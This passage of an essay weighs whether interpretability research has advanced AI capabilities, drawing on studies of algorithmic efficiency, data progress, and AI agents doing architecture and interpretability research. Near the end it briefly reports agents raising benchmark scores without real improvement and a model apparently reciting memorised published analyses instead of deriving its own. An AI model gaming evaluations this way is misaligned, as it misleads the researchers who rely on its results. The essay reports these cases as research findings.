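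Bucknall and colleagues did not rate interpretability. Of the areas they assessed, shared protocols, such as standards for reporting AI incidents, seemed to carry little risk of advancing capabilities because they mostly contain what all the parties already know. Interpretability is unlikely to carry so little risk, since its purpose is to discover how models work.

### Where the large efficiency gains came from

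Another way to judge the size of interpretability's spillover is to start from the largest known improvements and trace them back. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how fast training methods had improved, using 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They assumed that better methods act like extra parameters and extra data, and fitted

loss = A / (N eᵃʸ)^α + B / (D eᵇʸ)^β

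where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *y* the number of years since a reference date. The fitted values of *a* and *b* give the yearly rates of improvement. Because training compute is roughly proportional to *N* × *D*, the compute needed for a given performance halves every ln 2/(a + b) years. This came to about eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, sets this beside two other estimates that imply halving times of six and seven and a half months.

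At that rate, a 1.5-fold gain like the one from Baichuan's design equals nearly five months of progress. This assumes that every developer adopts the improvement and that the gain does not shrink in larger models, although Baichuan's did.

To find out which inventions had produced the progress, Gundlach and colleagues then removed modern components from small transformers one at a time and measured how much more compute the models needed. Most components, including newer activation functions and ways of encoding position, improved efficiency by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate estimates predicted a 21.7-fold gain over an LSTM, the recurrent design that preceded the transformer, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

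Two changes became much more valuable as compute grew. Replacing LSTMs with transformers gave an estimated gain of 352 at the compute levels of 2023. A further 3.7 came from the 2022 discovery, known as Chinchilla scaling, that developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. All the other changes they included added a factor of about 2.6. The total is about 3,360, and because gains multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare them by their logarithms:

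ln(352 × 3.7) / ln(3,360) ≈ 0.88

Neither of the two large changes, the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, began with mechanistic interpretability. Google researchers designed the transformer for machine translation in 2017, three years before Olah coined the field's name. Chinchilla scaling came from fitting curves to the losses of many training runs, which requires no knowledge of what the networks compute. Someone who counts all informal study of attention as interpretability, as Potts does, could give interpretability some credit for the smaller changes, but those are a minor part of the total.

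Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over the period, 6.5 times what Gundlach and colleagues could explain. On a logarithmic scale, about a fifth of the gain is unexplained. Better data and many small inventions could account for that fifth. Interpretability might have led to a few of these improvements, but there is no sign that it led to most of them. The size of the transformer's contribution is also uncertain, because the largest LSTM experiments used less than a hundred-thousandth of the compute for which Gundlach and colleagues report their result.

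Better data may improve model capabilities more than better model designs do. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports on small models trained on every combination of yearly model recipes and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. Newer data gave a gain of 12.0, compared with 3.7 for newer recipes. The data improved because developers collected more of the web and filtered it better, for instance with classifiers trained to predict which texts would raise a model's performance. Patel and Han caution that large models may depend less on careful filtering, and that the main value of many design changes was to make very large training runs possible. Interpretability tools for choosing data, such as sparse autoencoders that pick varied examples, are aimed at this larger source of gains, but researchers have mostly tested them on fine-tuning, not on the initial training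 that Patel and Han studied.

### What the published record can miss

These studies had little chance of detecting a contribution from interpretability. The work on induction heads appeared in 2022, and the Ho and Gundlach studies both stop in 2023. Patel and Han's study runs to 2025, but their latest recipe lists neither gated attention nor built-in attention sinks. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge agrees that data dominated in earlier years but sees signs that new architectures and training algorithms had begun to contribute more. The older studies would not show whether interpretability helped with these newer methods.

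Recent findings are hard to judge because their effects on capabilities can take years to appear. Two years or more passed between smeared keys and Baichuan's test of a similar change, and about two between the study that named attention sinks and OpenAI's models with built-in ones. A count in 2026 therefore mostly reflects findings from 2024 or earlier. Some gains could take even longer to appear because, according to Gundlach and colleagues, a change can look modest in a small model and become important only with much more compute. Interpretability researchers usually test ideas on small models, so they could overlook such a change or, just as easily, promote one whose benefit fades as models grow.

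Companies also keep their best methods private. Anson Ho, a lead author on the 2024 study, later admitted in Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* that he had treated all laboratories as equally advanced at any given time, which is clearly false. Published estimates of yearly progress range from a factor of about 1.1 to 300, and none fully accounts for the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant or a reasoning model. Developers have the most reason to use internal features in this later training, and they publish little about how much compute it takes.

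Researchers who follow Soares's advice in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* would withhold the findings most useful for capabilities first, and so would Anthropic under its internal review. A small public record of capabilities insights could therefore mean either that interpretability has produced few of them or that careful researchers have withheld several.

Citations can overstate or understate interpretability's influence on capabilities. The H3 team cited induction heads for a test that other researchers had used years earlier, which overstates the influence. An engineer who tries a gate after reading about attention sinks may cite only earlier work on gates, which understates it. A commenter on the forum post *A Rocket-Interpretability Analogy* saw no major contribution to capabilities that would not have happened anyway. The commenter also advised against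 relying mainly on the paper that introduces a technique for evidence that it works. By that standard, Xiaomi's adoption of OpenAI's sink term is better evidence than most of the original papers, because a second company tested the idea and then built a large model with it. But the commenter also thought that companies choose research directions partly based on their leaders' tastes and which engineers are free. If so, a finding that nobody has adopted may still be useful.

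### When AI systems do the research

AI agents could shorten the delay between a finding and its use. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher quoted by Patel and Han, says that many past improvements in training data came from steps that automated researchers could simply try, such as training on different data and comparing the results. Many interpretability findings can be followed up in the same way. Once a paper shows that a certain component fails on long texts, an agent could test dozens of replacements without waiting for an engineer to take up the problem.

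AI agents already work on the kind of design that followed from research on recall. *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes teams of agents that propose, review and implement new forms of linear attention, with the same training compute for each design. The teams produced a new architecture, but the paper warns that agents may overlook earlier work, or raise their scores on the chosen tests without improving a model more broadly.

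An agent may not use a finding even when it is available. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) follows one agent as it designed an image model under an unusual restriction that ruled out the standard form of attention. The agent rediscovered several well-known results and found that one piece of standard advice did not hold in the new setting. But it failed to discover other results even though its instructions named them.

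Agents can also do the interpretability research itself. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) gives them 20 tasks in which they must find the feature for a given concept among more than 131,000 in one of Google's Gemma 2 models. They write contrasting texts, see which features respond, and are scored partly on whether the chosen feature can steer the model. However, an agent that succeeds on a known problem may only be repeating a published explanation, which doesn't show that it could find a new one or use it to improve a model. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to match human explanations of several circuits, but the model had apparently memorised at least one of the published analyses and could guess others from superficial cues.

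Automation could make interpretability more or less important to capabilities. Olah's bet depended on whether understanding beats automated search, and agents make search easier by doing the engineers' work. But large training runs would still take a lot of compute. If the most valuable changes only show their benefits at large scale, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest, a developer with thousands of agents would still have enough compute to test only a few ideas properly. Understanding models well enough to predict which ideas will fail would then save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI notes that compute may be less of a bottleneck for improving data, where small experiments might be enough.

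Faster research would also help safety, but perhaps less than it helps capabilities. Agents progress fastest when they can check each attempt against a score, which strengthens Segerie's argument that insights are easier to use for capabilities. Benchmarks such as *SAEScientist-Bench* score agents on finding and steering features, but a developer can use a well-chosen feature to improve a product as easily as to audit it.
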